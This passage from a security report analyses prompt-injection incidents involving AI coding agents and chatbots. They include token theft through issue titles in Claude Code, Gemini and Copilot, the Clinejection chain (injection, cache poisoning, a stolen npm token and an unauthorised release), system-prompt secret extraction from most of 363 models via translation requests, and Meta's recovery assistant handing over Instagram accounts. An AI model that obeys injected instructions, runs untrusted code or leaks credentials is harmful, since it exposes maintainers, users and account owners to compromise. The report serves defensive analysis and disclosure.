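Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. The company asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens, and he confirmed that it could. In November it paid him $100 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It also updated its documentation and blocked the command Guan had used to list running processes. Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google also added further warnings to the model's standing instructions (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

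GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with parts of the agent's code, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent the exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but called the exposure a known consequence of the current design that it was "actively exploring ways to further restrict".

Anthropic explained that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Some coverage traces a warning of this kind to a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. According to OODA Loop's headline, one vendor's system card "predicted" the leak, but the summary below it neither names nor quotes the card. In Guan's account, Anthropic's statement about the action was made in connection with his report and does not come from a system card.

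Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is dated 5 February 2026, four months after Guan reported the flaw, so it came too late to serve as a prediction. According to VentureBeat, the card gives prompt injection results by type of environment. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The coding result is a poor guide to the safety of Claude Code Security Review, which ran without restrictions on its tools.

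The AI Now Institute's later *Exploit Brief* also describes a working attack on coding agents. The attack targeted Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while they searched software for vulnerabilities. It ended with the attacker's code running on the machine.

### Should flaws in agents get a CVE number?

When the reports appeared in April 2026, none of the three companies had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number. According to The Next Web, Guan's main complaint concerned people using old versions. Many projects pin the actions they use, so their workflows keep running one exact version until someone edits the file. Security scanners look for CVE numbers, so they would not have flagged the old version, and a maintainer who never read Guan's post had no other notice.

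The companies had a reason to treat these flaws differently. A CVE entry normally describes a mistake in particular versions of a product that a later version corrects, whereas no update removes prompt injection. The Next Web accepts that there is no established procedure for such flaws yet, but objects that a stolen token does the same damage however the thief obtained it.

That objection seems right for these three cases, because much of what failed was ordinary software. Anthropic's action gave the agent tools it did not need, and GitHub's filter missed two processes. Both flaws were in identifiable versions. Microsoft had also assigned EchoLeak a CVE number even though customers did not need to do anything, while customers in these three cases had steps to take but got no CVE number.

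Still, a number alone would have helped them less than Guan's complaint suggests. The new version of Anthropic's action blocks one command, but Guan points out that another command reaches the same data, though he did not attempt a full attack on that version. Google added warnings but left the agent with the same tools. An advisory would have been more useful if it had told maintainers to change which outsiders can start the job, which tools the agent may use, and which secrets the job receives. Guan recommends listing what the agent may do and refusing everything else, because a list of forbidden commands will always miss some.

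In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit with a single malicious GitHub issue. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three companies released mitigations and that Anthropic assigned a CVE number to the flaw in Claude Code.

### How a credential spreads

Guan's attacks started with keys that maintainers had stored properly, but many other keys are written directly into public code. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, cite the security company GitGuardian, which detected 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub code during 2024, 25 per cent more than in 2023. They add that this is a vendor's measurement and does not show that the keys still worked.

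They divide the exposure of a credential in an agent system into five stages:

1. **Introduction.** Someone puts a reusable secret into a message, a prompt template, a source file or the configuration of a tool.
2. **Propagation.** The system copies it into the model's input, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code or error messages.
3. **Trigger.** An injected instruction, a malicious tool or an ordinary mistake by the model leads to a request to disclose or misuse it.
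4. **Execution.** The credential's permissions allow a harmful action, such as deleting data or using paid computing.
5. **Persistence.** The credential keeps working outside the original session, so a thief can use it from anywhere.

When a user pastes a key into a chat window, the system may keep it in the chat history, a log and the agent's long-term memory, and deleting the message may not delete the other copies. An attacker could steal the key later with an injection that gets the agent to search its memory.

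In Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool, the key was in the job's environment but not in the model's input until the malicious title got the agent to fetch it. The software then copied the key to the comment and the log. Execution and persistence would have followed only if someone had used the key. Keeping secrets out of prompts is necessary but would not have prevented this leak, because an agent that can run commands can read secrets held on the machine where it runs.

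### Secrets in the system prompt

Some developers put secrets in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, and tell the model not to reveal them. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested how reliably models follow such an instruction. They used a snapshot of the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, taken on 6 October 2026 and containing 363 entries. They gave every model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to disclose it in any form.

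The attacker was OpenCode, an AI coding agent running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. It could send any message an ordinary user could. An attack succeeded if the exact code appeared in a reply. The software hid the code from the attacking agent to stop it from carrying the answer from one model to the next.

The agent extracted the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82 per cent. Another 50 held out, and 17 could not be tested because they were unavailable, age-restricted or did not work with text. Of the models that could be tested, 86 per cent gave up the code. Most needed little persuasion:

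- Prepared techniques took 234 models. A request to translate the instructions into French took 116 of these in a single message.
- Techniques drawn from the research literature took two more.
- The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and took 59.
- With the researcher steering again, more than 2,500 further conversations produced one.

French succeeded partly because the agent tried it early. The agent removed each model from the list after one success, so it tried later languages only on models that had already resisted. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not repeat attempts on the same model to measure how often it would fail.

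Most of the newest models from the large laboratories resisted the attack, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some fairly recent models from the same companies failed, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5. This suggests that the large laboratories' training has improved, although a model that resisted this attacker might still fail against a better one. Cheaper and older models remain available, and developers who choose one to save money get much weaker protection.

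The 82 per cent figure comes from a test of models without tools, documents or memory, so it is not a failure rate for products. The attacker typed to the models directly, so the test did not cover indirect prompt injection. The code had no stated purpose, and a model might guard something labelled as a bank password more carefully. A real product may also check replies before showing them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite evidence closer to products, a 2025 survey of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT, of which 92.2 per cent were vulnerable to extraction of their system prompts. Those prompts did not necessarily contain secrets. In either case, developers should not put keys in system prompts, as OWASP also advises.

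### Keeping the key away from the agent

Kenney and colleagues propose a design called vault-mediated execution, which keeps secret keys out of everything the agent can see. A separate, trusted component holds the keys. The agent names the connector it wants to use, such as the one for GitHub, and sends its request without a key. The trusted component adds the key before forwarding the request, but only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector. The agent receives the response but never the key, so it has no key to post in a comment.

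They tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs. They made 16 checks and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. One check required a request to GitHub made with the vault's help to succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed all the others.

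The GitHub request succeeded although the code supplied no key. None of the 20 environment variables contained anything resembling a credential. The researchers checked 12 places where keys are usually stored, and none existed. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. The sandbox had no connector for OpenAI, and a request to OpenAI failed for lack of a key, so the vault had not sent GitHub's key to the wrong company. All 16 checks had the expected result.

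One connector, for an economic data service, failed because the vault sent the key in the request's header while the service expected it in the web address. The service refused the request and nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues count this as a configuration failure, not a security failure, and use it to show that storing keys centrally does not guarantee that they are set up correctly.

The paper acknowledges that sixteen checks by one company's staff on its own product are a weak basis for general claims. The staff ran each check only once, and did not test what happens when a permitted site is malicious or redirects a request elsewhere. They also did not verify the encryption, the separation between customers or the audit logs.

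Guan's work on Copilot points to another gap in the listed checks. They looked at the environment of the process that ran the test code, but in Copilot that environment also contained no secrets, because the secrets were in neighbouring processes. This would not matter if the vault adds keys somewhere the sandbox cannot reach, as its design intends, but the published checks do not establish that it does.

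Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, using their own judgement on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The scores fell less for indirect prompt injection, from 25 to 12, and for a connector with excessive permissions, from 20 to 15. A vault hides the key without limiting what the key allows. If Guan's title had reached an agent with a vault and a GitHub connector, the agent could not have published the GitHub token, but it could still have used the connector to change the project's code.

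## From an issue title to a software release: the Cline compromise

On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline's command-line program also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. Guan's demonstrations on GitHub had ended with copied keys, but here someone used a stolen credential to publish a release that reached people who had never interacted with the project's GitHub page.

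Cline published its own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), a week after the release. Security researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness in December 2025 and described it in *Clinejection* (2026) eight days before the release.

### What the triage job could do

Programmers use Cline as an extension to a code editor, such as VS Code, or as a command-line program. The command-line program is a package on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install software.

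On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a CI/CD workflow to triage new issues. Whenever someone opened an issue, Anthropic's Claude read it, looked through the code and wrote a first reply, which saved the maintainers time. The job had narrow GitHub permissions that let it write to issues and read the code but not change it. According to Khan, the only secret the job could directly access was the Anthropic API key used to call Claude.

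But the maintainers let any GitHub user start the job, and they gave Claude a shell, a tool that runs whatever command it receives. The job also copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Rizwan later wrote that this combination is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the project. In an issue title, he asked Claude to install a package before continuing, and Claude did so in every attempt. A package can include a script that runs on installation, so Khan's code ran without Claude reading it.

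### How the weak job could reach the release job

An attacker with a shell in the triage job could steal the Anthropic key and run up a bill, but could not publish anything, because that job had no access to the publishing tokens. The tokens belonged to the jobs that released a test version of Cline every night, and the triage job shared a cache with those jobs.

A cache stores files so that jobs don't have to download or build them again. Cline's nightly release used one for the software libraries that Cline depends on. On GitHub, any job that runs on a project's main branch can read from and write to that branch's cache. Willison (2026) attributes the problem to the triage job and the nightly release using the same name for their stored libraries. Khan and Rizwan describe a wider problem, because an attacker inside the triage job could write to the cache even if the job itself didn't use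 caching.

GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries once a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker in the triage job could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine libraries, and then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would fetch and run the altered files, giving the attacker control of a machine that held publishing tokens. Khan points out that this technique, known as cache poisoning, had become much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting entries immediately instead of once every 24 hours.

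A maintainer reviewing the triage job's permissions would have found read-only access to the code and no publishing tokens. But those permissions didn't limit what the job could put in the cache, and nothing checked who had written the cached files when they crossed the trust boundary into the nightly job.

The tokens for nightly versions could also publish ordinary ones. VS Code's marketplace and OpenVSX, another site that distributes extensions, issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and ordinary extensions under the same identity. An npm token can cover a single package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline's own release process required a maintainer to approve each ordinary release, but someone with a copy of the npm token could publish from any computer without that approval.

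### The report, the disclosure and the release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and gets no answer beyond a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens a hostile issue on Cline's page |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in an unusual way |
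| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the triage job within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that stolen Cline tokens still work, and Khan informs Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes the unauthorised version, 2.3.0 |
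| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and seven minutes later marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

Khan's private report went unanswered for 39 days. In its message of 11 February, Cline told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

Removing the job closed the entry point, but any token already copied would still work until it was cancelled. Cline therefore had to rotate its credentials, which means issuing new ones and cancelling the old. It did this correctly for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

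Cline's staff checked the rotation on the npm page where an organisation manages its tokens. The page listed no active tokens, so they took the rotation to be complete, but the exposed token did not appear in that view. Rizwan doesn't explain why. The token probably belonged to a user account and not to the organisation, in which case the organisation's list could be empty while the token still worked. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026), Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs examined the data that npm publishes with each release. A user account named clinebotorg had published version 2.3.0, and Plate concluded that the attacker held a long-lived token of that account. Cline could have avoided the mistake by testing whether npm still accepted the old token.

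The anonymous email gave Cline another chance to find the error, because its sender claimed to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked. Cline replied to Khan that it had revoked every earlier token and had checked every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that were unauthorised. Checking releases was a sound way to learn whether anyone had already misused a token, but it could not show whether anyone still had a working one. After the unauthorised release, Cline wrote to Khan that he had been right and that "we should have investigated that more carefully".

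Two later accounts, Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, say that Cline rotated its credentials again on 11 February. But in its correction to Khan, Cline dates the error to 9 February and says that the exposed token remained active. The release six days after the supposed second rotation fits Cline's version.

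### How the attacker got the token

Cline says the attacker published version 2.3.0 with the npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. The public record supports this, since the release came from a user account and lacked the signed record of origin that Cline's automated releases carried.

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the token, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states. Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" do through the issue title and the cache, and he credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, but he doesn't describe the theft.

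Strong circumstantial evidence supports the route through the cache. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, searched archives of public GitHub activity that keep copies of deleted material. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he reports that on 28 January an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened an issue on Cline's page, with a title copied from one of Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". GitHub no longer shows the account, and Bargury writes that he could not recover the script that the title led to.

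The nightly jobs began to fail three days later. Khan had released a public tool that demonstrates cache poisoning, and he recognised that the failures showed a mark the tool leaves when it doesn't work properly. In his original post he said he did not know whether the attacker had come in through the triage job, though it was the most obvious path. But in a later update, quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, he writes that another person found his test and used it to attack Cline and obtain the credentials.

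No published log shows a token leaving the nightly job, and nothing ties the account of 28 January to whoever published version 2.3.0. Khan's timeline describes the publisher only as "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. Bargury has high confidence that one person was behind both the account and the release. He also dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the hostile issue appeared, but a thief who used the cache would have had to wait for a nightly run.

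Several accounts present the inference as fact. Bargury's first note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the issue the confirmed point of entry. The Hacker News (2026) describes Khan's chain and adds that "this is exactly what happened", but its evidence shows only that someone used the npm token, not how they got it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the triage job and the cache, a wording that fits the evidence better.

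If Bargury is right about the hostile issue of 28 January, Khan's publication on 9 February did not cause the theft. Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but Cline had removed the triage job by then, and the person who published the release needed only the token.

Khan may still have shown the attacker the method without meaning to. He tested it on a public copy of Cline's project, so from 2 January anyone could read his test issues, while his report to Cline stayed private. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. A private copy would have been safer, although Khan notes that Aikido Security had already publicly described the same mistake in other projects.

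Bargury also believes the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. The same account had just attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters, and the Cline release installed a legitimate program. This would explain why the program was harmless, but not why a researcher would send an unauthorised release to real users when showing Cline the token would have proved the flaw existed.

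### Downloads and machines

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous version, byte for byte, and differed only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw.

The figure of 4,000 comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026) by Sai Likhith of StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm for suspicious releases. Likhith reports that npm recorded about 4,000 downloads of the version before Cline marked it as one to avoid. grith's headline calls these 4,000 "developer machines", although the article itself counts downloads. Krebs on Security (2026) refers to "thousands of systems" with OpenClaw installed.

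A download count doesn't give the number of machines, because one developer may download a package several times, and an automated job may download it on every run and then discard the machine. Security companies also download new packages to examine them. The figure is also about normal for Cline's package. Plate counted 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours.

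Microsoft's threat intelligence team, as quoted by The Hacker News, saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day and attributed it to the Cline release, but gave no number.

### A harmless program and a dangerous token

OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory, rates the severity low. Plate agrees and writes that the attack had "more the character of a prank". OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the script did not start the background service through which OpenClaw receives requests. He sees no need for users to replace their passwords and keys.

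Likhith took a much darker view than Plate, though Plate's view of the harm actually done seems better supported. Likhith thought OpenClaw could give an attacker a lasting foothold on a machine, because it can run commands and read the whole disk, and its background service normally keeps running after a restart. But according to Plate, the script never started that service. Likhith also pointed to a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions from before 29 January, but the script fetched the newest version, which should already have contained the fix. No one has reported a theft from an affected machine. Snyk still advised people who had installed the release to replace any credentials on the machine.

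SafeDep points out that the same kind of script could have installed a program to steal credentials. Software developers are attractive targets because their machines often hold keys to their employers' systems. Bargury objected to the low rating on these grounds, writing that "this is as high as it gets".

Cline's editor extension, which had passed 5 million installs, could have caused the most harm. VS Code can update extensions automatically, and an extension runs with all of its user's permissions, so a thief with the marketplace token could have sent malicious code to a very large number of developers without their choosing to install it. Cline ended this risk by rotating the token on 9 February, but if the thief took all the tokens in late January, the risk had lasted more than a week. Cline checked every release from that period on all its distribution channels and found nothing unauthorised.

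The advisory's rating reflects what the attacker chose to install, but Cline had no control that would have kept a worse script out of the release. StepSecurity's system flagged the version 14 minutes after it appeared, but almost eight hours passed before Cline replaced it.

### What Cline changed

Most of Cline's changes correspond to a particular step in the chain:

| Change | Step it blocks |
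|---|---|
| Cline removed the AI triage jobs, and any future ones will have read-only access and no shell | An issue title leads an agent to run a stranger's code |
| Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache | Altered files pass from a weak job to a release job |
| Cline no longer has long-lived npm tokens, and publishes to npm only through GitHub Actions | A thief publishes from his own computer with a copied token |
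| Staff check a rotation against the actual credential, for example by testing that the old one no longer works | An exposed token survives because a management page doesn't list it |
| Cline is setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports, with deadlines (in progress) | A known flaw stays open for weeks |

The change to npm publishing relies on trusted publishing. For each release, GitHub confirms the identity of the job that sends it, and npm gives that job permission to publish for a short time. A stolen credential would therefore soon stop working. Someone who controlled the release job could still publish while it ran, so Cline also needed to keep the cache out of that job.

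Cline may have had much of this arrangement already. Likhith found that Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing, and Plate concluded from the same kind of data that the maintainers had enabled it but had not switched off the older tokens. According to grith, Cline wasn't using trusted publishing at the time. The published data support Likhith and Plate. If they are right, the important part of the change was to stop accepting the older tokens, which npm's documentation strongly recommends.

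Khan had also advised Cline to publish its nightly versions as a separate package, with tokens that could publish nothing else. Rizwan's list of changes doesn't include this. With a separate package, another attacker who got into a nightly job would be able to tamper only with test versions, which far fewer people install.

People who install packages can also protect themselves to some extent. StepSecurity sells a check that blocks any npm version less than two days old, reasoning that security companies find most malicious releases within a day. The check would have blocked version 2.3.0, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless someone made an exception. Plate suggests looking for the signed record of origin and being wary when a package that used to have one no longer does. He adds that developers can do this by hand only for the few packages they choose themselves. Tools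 such as npm would have to automatically check the hundreds or thousands of other packages that those bring in.

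## Instagram's account recovery assistant and 20,225 accounts

The bicycle shop could have limited its assistant to the orders of the person who opened the ticket, provided it knew who that person was. A company that helps people recover locked accounts can't assume it knows who is asking, because that person is not logged in. From 17 April to 31 May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool to send password resets to their own email addresses. These takeovers relied on one missing comparison, whereas the attack on Cline had depended on several weaknesses in a row.

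### A recovery request, step by step

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025 and extended it to all accounts on both services in March 2026. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the assistant could reset passwords itself, and Meta advertised it with the words "Solutions, not just suggestions". Users needed a faster way to recover accounts. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) describes weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system to recover a valuable account.

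Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the recovery tool, known internally as "High Touch Support", worked. A user who was locked out could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The software should have refused if the address the user gave differed from the one on the account, but it didn't check this properly and sent the link to the address the attacker gave. The attacker then chose a new password and logged in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

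Press accounts are based mostly on videos that hackers posted on Telegram. Krebs on Security describes an attacker who used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town. He started a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him reset the password. International Business Times UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026) reports that TechCrunch verified that a code had reached an attacker's mailbox.

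The code proved only that the attacker could read a mailbox he had just named, and his apparent location proved little more. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) quotes Meta's claim in December that its systems recognised familiar devices and locations "better than ever". An unfamiliar location is a useful warning sign, but a familiar one is weak evidence of identity, because a whole town shares it and a VPN can imitate it. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) adds that some attackers apparently passed a stricter check with fake videos made from the target's own Instagram pictures. Meta's letter doesn't mention the fake videos.

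| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Meta extends the assistant to all accounts |
| 17 April | Earliest misuse, according to Meta's filing in Maine |
| 31 May | Instructions spread on Telegram. Meta discovers the misuse and disables the tool |
| 1 June | First press reports. Meta announces that it has resolved the issue |
| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts |
| 5 June | Meta writes to state attorneys general |
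| 19 June | Date given by Meta for formal notices to users |

Some attackers wanted attention and posted pro-Iranian messages from the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and from the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Others wanted the usernames, because short ones sell for high prices. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal Meta documents, that attackers took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts.

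### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Most early reports said that hackers had tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion. Meta, however, wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path". In Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, a spokesperson said that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

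If the attackers tricked the model, it had some way to recognise a bad request and they persuaded it not to refuse. Better training or stricter instructions might have prevented many of the takeovers. If Meta is right, the model passed on a request and the software behind it carried it out without making the comparison. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have had the same flaw, and no improvement to the model would have reliably fixed it.

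The published conversation supports Meta on this point. The attacker asked in a few plain sentences for a new email address on an account, without inventing any authority, hiding any text or trying to override the developer's instructions. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot in a way that allowed a takeover in one step. But Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos called it a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's.

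They disagree partly over the definition. Sinnott's label fits if it covers any manipulation that makes a chatbot act against its purpose, but fits poorly if the text's author must lack the authority to instruct the model, because anyone using a support chat is entitled to ask for account recovery. The attacker had no right to that particular account, but the model could not have detected this from his words, because an honest owner who had lost an old mailbox would have typed much the same.

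Still, "functioned as intended" is too generous. Meta built the recovery tool as one product, including the software that sent the links, and that product gave strangers access to other people's accounts. Meta hasn't published the model's instructions or its logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was also supposed to check the address and failed to. Meta also had a commercial reason to say the AI wasn't at fault. Isaac and Tan note that it had just introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use for customer service.

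### Checking identity inside the tool

Malwarebytes calls the assistant a confused deputy, and the case closely resembles that of Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing file that a user had named. Here the attacker named the account and the destination for its reset link, and the recovery system had the authority to reset any account's password.

A developer could instruct the model to ask for proof of ownership, but the model's decision would then depend on the conversation, which the attacker partly writes. Ordinary software has to compare the addresses after the model makes its tool call and before any link goes out. In an even simpler design, the tool would accept only an account name and send the link to the stored email address. Whatever the attacker wrote, he could do no worse than fill the owner's inbox with unwanted reset messages.

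This would leave out people who can no longer open their old mailbox, including those whose account a hijacker has already linked to another address. They probably need help most. According to the blog quoted by Krebs on Security, relinking a lost email address was one of the tasks Meta built the assistant to do. These users need a separate procedure based on other evidence, such as a code sent to a phone they registered earlier. Meta could also write to the old address and wait a few days before making the change, so that the real owner can object. But this would also delay honest users, and Meta had introduced the assistant to make recovery faster.

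### What the number counts

Meta reported a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). In the Nebraska letter, Meta says it counted 37 users in that state whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had not turned on 2FA, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably accessed. Meta calls this count an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners.

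SecurityWeek applies the same rule to the national filing and concludes that the true total could be smaller. But *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the this week in security article that first reported the figure, gives it as "at least 20,225". The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* uses both descriptions. Meta's wording is the better guide to the accounts it examined.

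But the upper bound holds only if Meta found all the misuse. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that people on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, several weeks before Meta's start date of 17 April. Meta doesn't explain how it chose that date. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes further lost accounts on 2 June and claims on Telegram that the method still worked. Some of the accounts' owners may only then have noticed a takeover from the weekend, and nobody seems to have tested the Telegram claims publicly.

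Reports also differed on whether 2FA stopped the attack. Engadget at first reported that the attack worked even on accounts with 2FA. The hackers who released the video said it didn't, which is consistent with Meta's description of the login step. 2FA probably explains part of the gap between 20,225 and the larger figure in Isaac and Tan's headline. The internal documents list about 34,000 affected accounts, of which 20,000 were breached. The other 14,000 may include accounts where an attacker obtained a reset but 2FA stopped the login, though Isaac and Tan don't say so.

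Neither the Maine entry nor the Nebraska letter states whether 20,225 is a worldwide or a US total, but the state figures suggest it is worldwide. Maine and Nebraska together have about one per cent of the US population, so a US total of that size should include roughly 200 people from the two states. Meta counted 67 there, which scales up to about 6,700 victims in the United States, or about a third of the total. The estimate is rough, because attackers may have preferred accounts in larger states, but that preference would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference.

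### What an intruder could see

Meta lists the information that was potentially accessible in each account:

- email address and phone number
- date of birth
- posts, photos, videos and stories
- direct messages
- account activity and history of interactions
- profile text and photo
- connected accounts and linked services

Meta says it doesn't know what personal information the intruders accessed, if any. Someone who only wanted to sell a username had no need to read the account's messages. But any intruder who did read them would also have seen what other people wrote, and a count of account holders doesn't include those people.

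The Instagram attack affected far fewer accounts than a 2018 Facebook breach, which affected about 29 million. Nikita Bier, head of product at the rival network X, nonetheless called it "easily the biggest breach in Meta/Facebook history", according to International Business Times UK. The attack was unusual mainly because it required so little skill.

### When an intrusion becomes a reportable breach

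The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to report stolen personal data. Each state has its own law protecting its residents, so a company with victims in many states has to notify many authorities about one incident. These laws typically apply when someone obtains, without permission, a person's name together with a sensitive item, such as a social security number or bank details. They usually don't cover photos and private messages.

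Some state laws also cover access to online accounts. Nebraska's law includes a username or email address combined with a password that opens an account, and Maine's list includes account passwords. Meta doesn't name the provision it was acting under, and the field for the type of information acquired is empty in Maine's public entry. These provisions don't fit the incident perfectly, because the intruders set the passwords themselves rather than stealing existing ones. Meta may have decided that reporting was safer.

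Meta discovered the misuse on 31 May and sent its letters five days later. The Maine entry gives 19 June as the date for notifying users electronically, which is within the 30 days that Maine allows once a company knows of a breach and has established its scope. Business Today (2026) reported on 4 June that Instagram was already emailing people about suspicious activity on their accounts. Instagram asked the recipients to secure their accounts, whereas a formal notice also has to explain what happened.

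The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. It covers any information about an identifiable person, so direct messages and dates of birth count without a password or a bank number. A personal data breach is a failure of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of such data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. The main duties are as follows:

- The company responsible for the data must tell its regulator without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can supply details in stages.
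- If the risk to people is likely to be high, the company must also tell them directly without undue delay. There are exceptions, for example if the data were encrypted and the intruder can't read them.
- A supplier that handles data for another company must tell that company, which then decides whether to notify.
- The company must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

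The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) is Meta's lead regulator in the EU, as a decision in an unrelated complaint confirms. If some of the hijacked accounts belonged to people in the EU, as the worldwide estimate suggests, strangers had access to their private messages, and it is hard to see how Meta could have called that unlikely to harm anyone. The 72 hours would have ended on 3 June. Meta told Gizmodo that it was notifying regulators "consistent with our obligations" but didn't name them or give dates. In December 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over the 2018 Facebook breach, including €11 million for an incomplete notification and poor records.

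A flaw like EchoLeak, which has no known victims, may trigger none of these duties, because the notification rules apply once unauthorised access or some other loss of security has affected someone's data. Meta still had a duty to notify even though it couldn't say what the Instagram intruders had read, because under the GDPR logging in to a stranger's account is already unauthorised access.

The distinction depends on the company being able to tell whether anyone used the flaw. A company with poor logs may find no sign of misuse, and so report nothing, even though someone did use it. The GDPR partly addresses this by requiring suitable security whether or not a breach occurs, but a regulator has little reason to look into a flaw that no one has reported.

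### Meta's remedies and the aftermath

Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the misuse and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It also put the affected accounts behind a security checkpoint, which required users to prove their identity again, and told the owners to choose new passwords. The checkpoint mattered because cancelling a link does not lock out an attacker who has already changed the password.

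Meta promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, so that the software compares email addresses with existing account information before starting any reset. It also began a review of similar recovery procedures across its other services. The letter doesn't explain how people who have lost their old mailbox would get back in.

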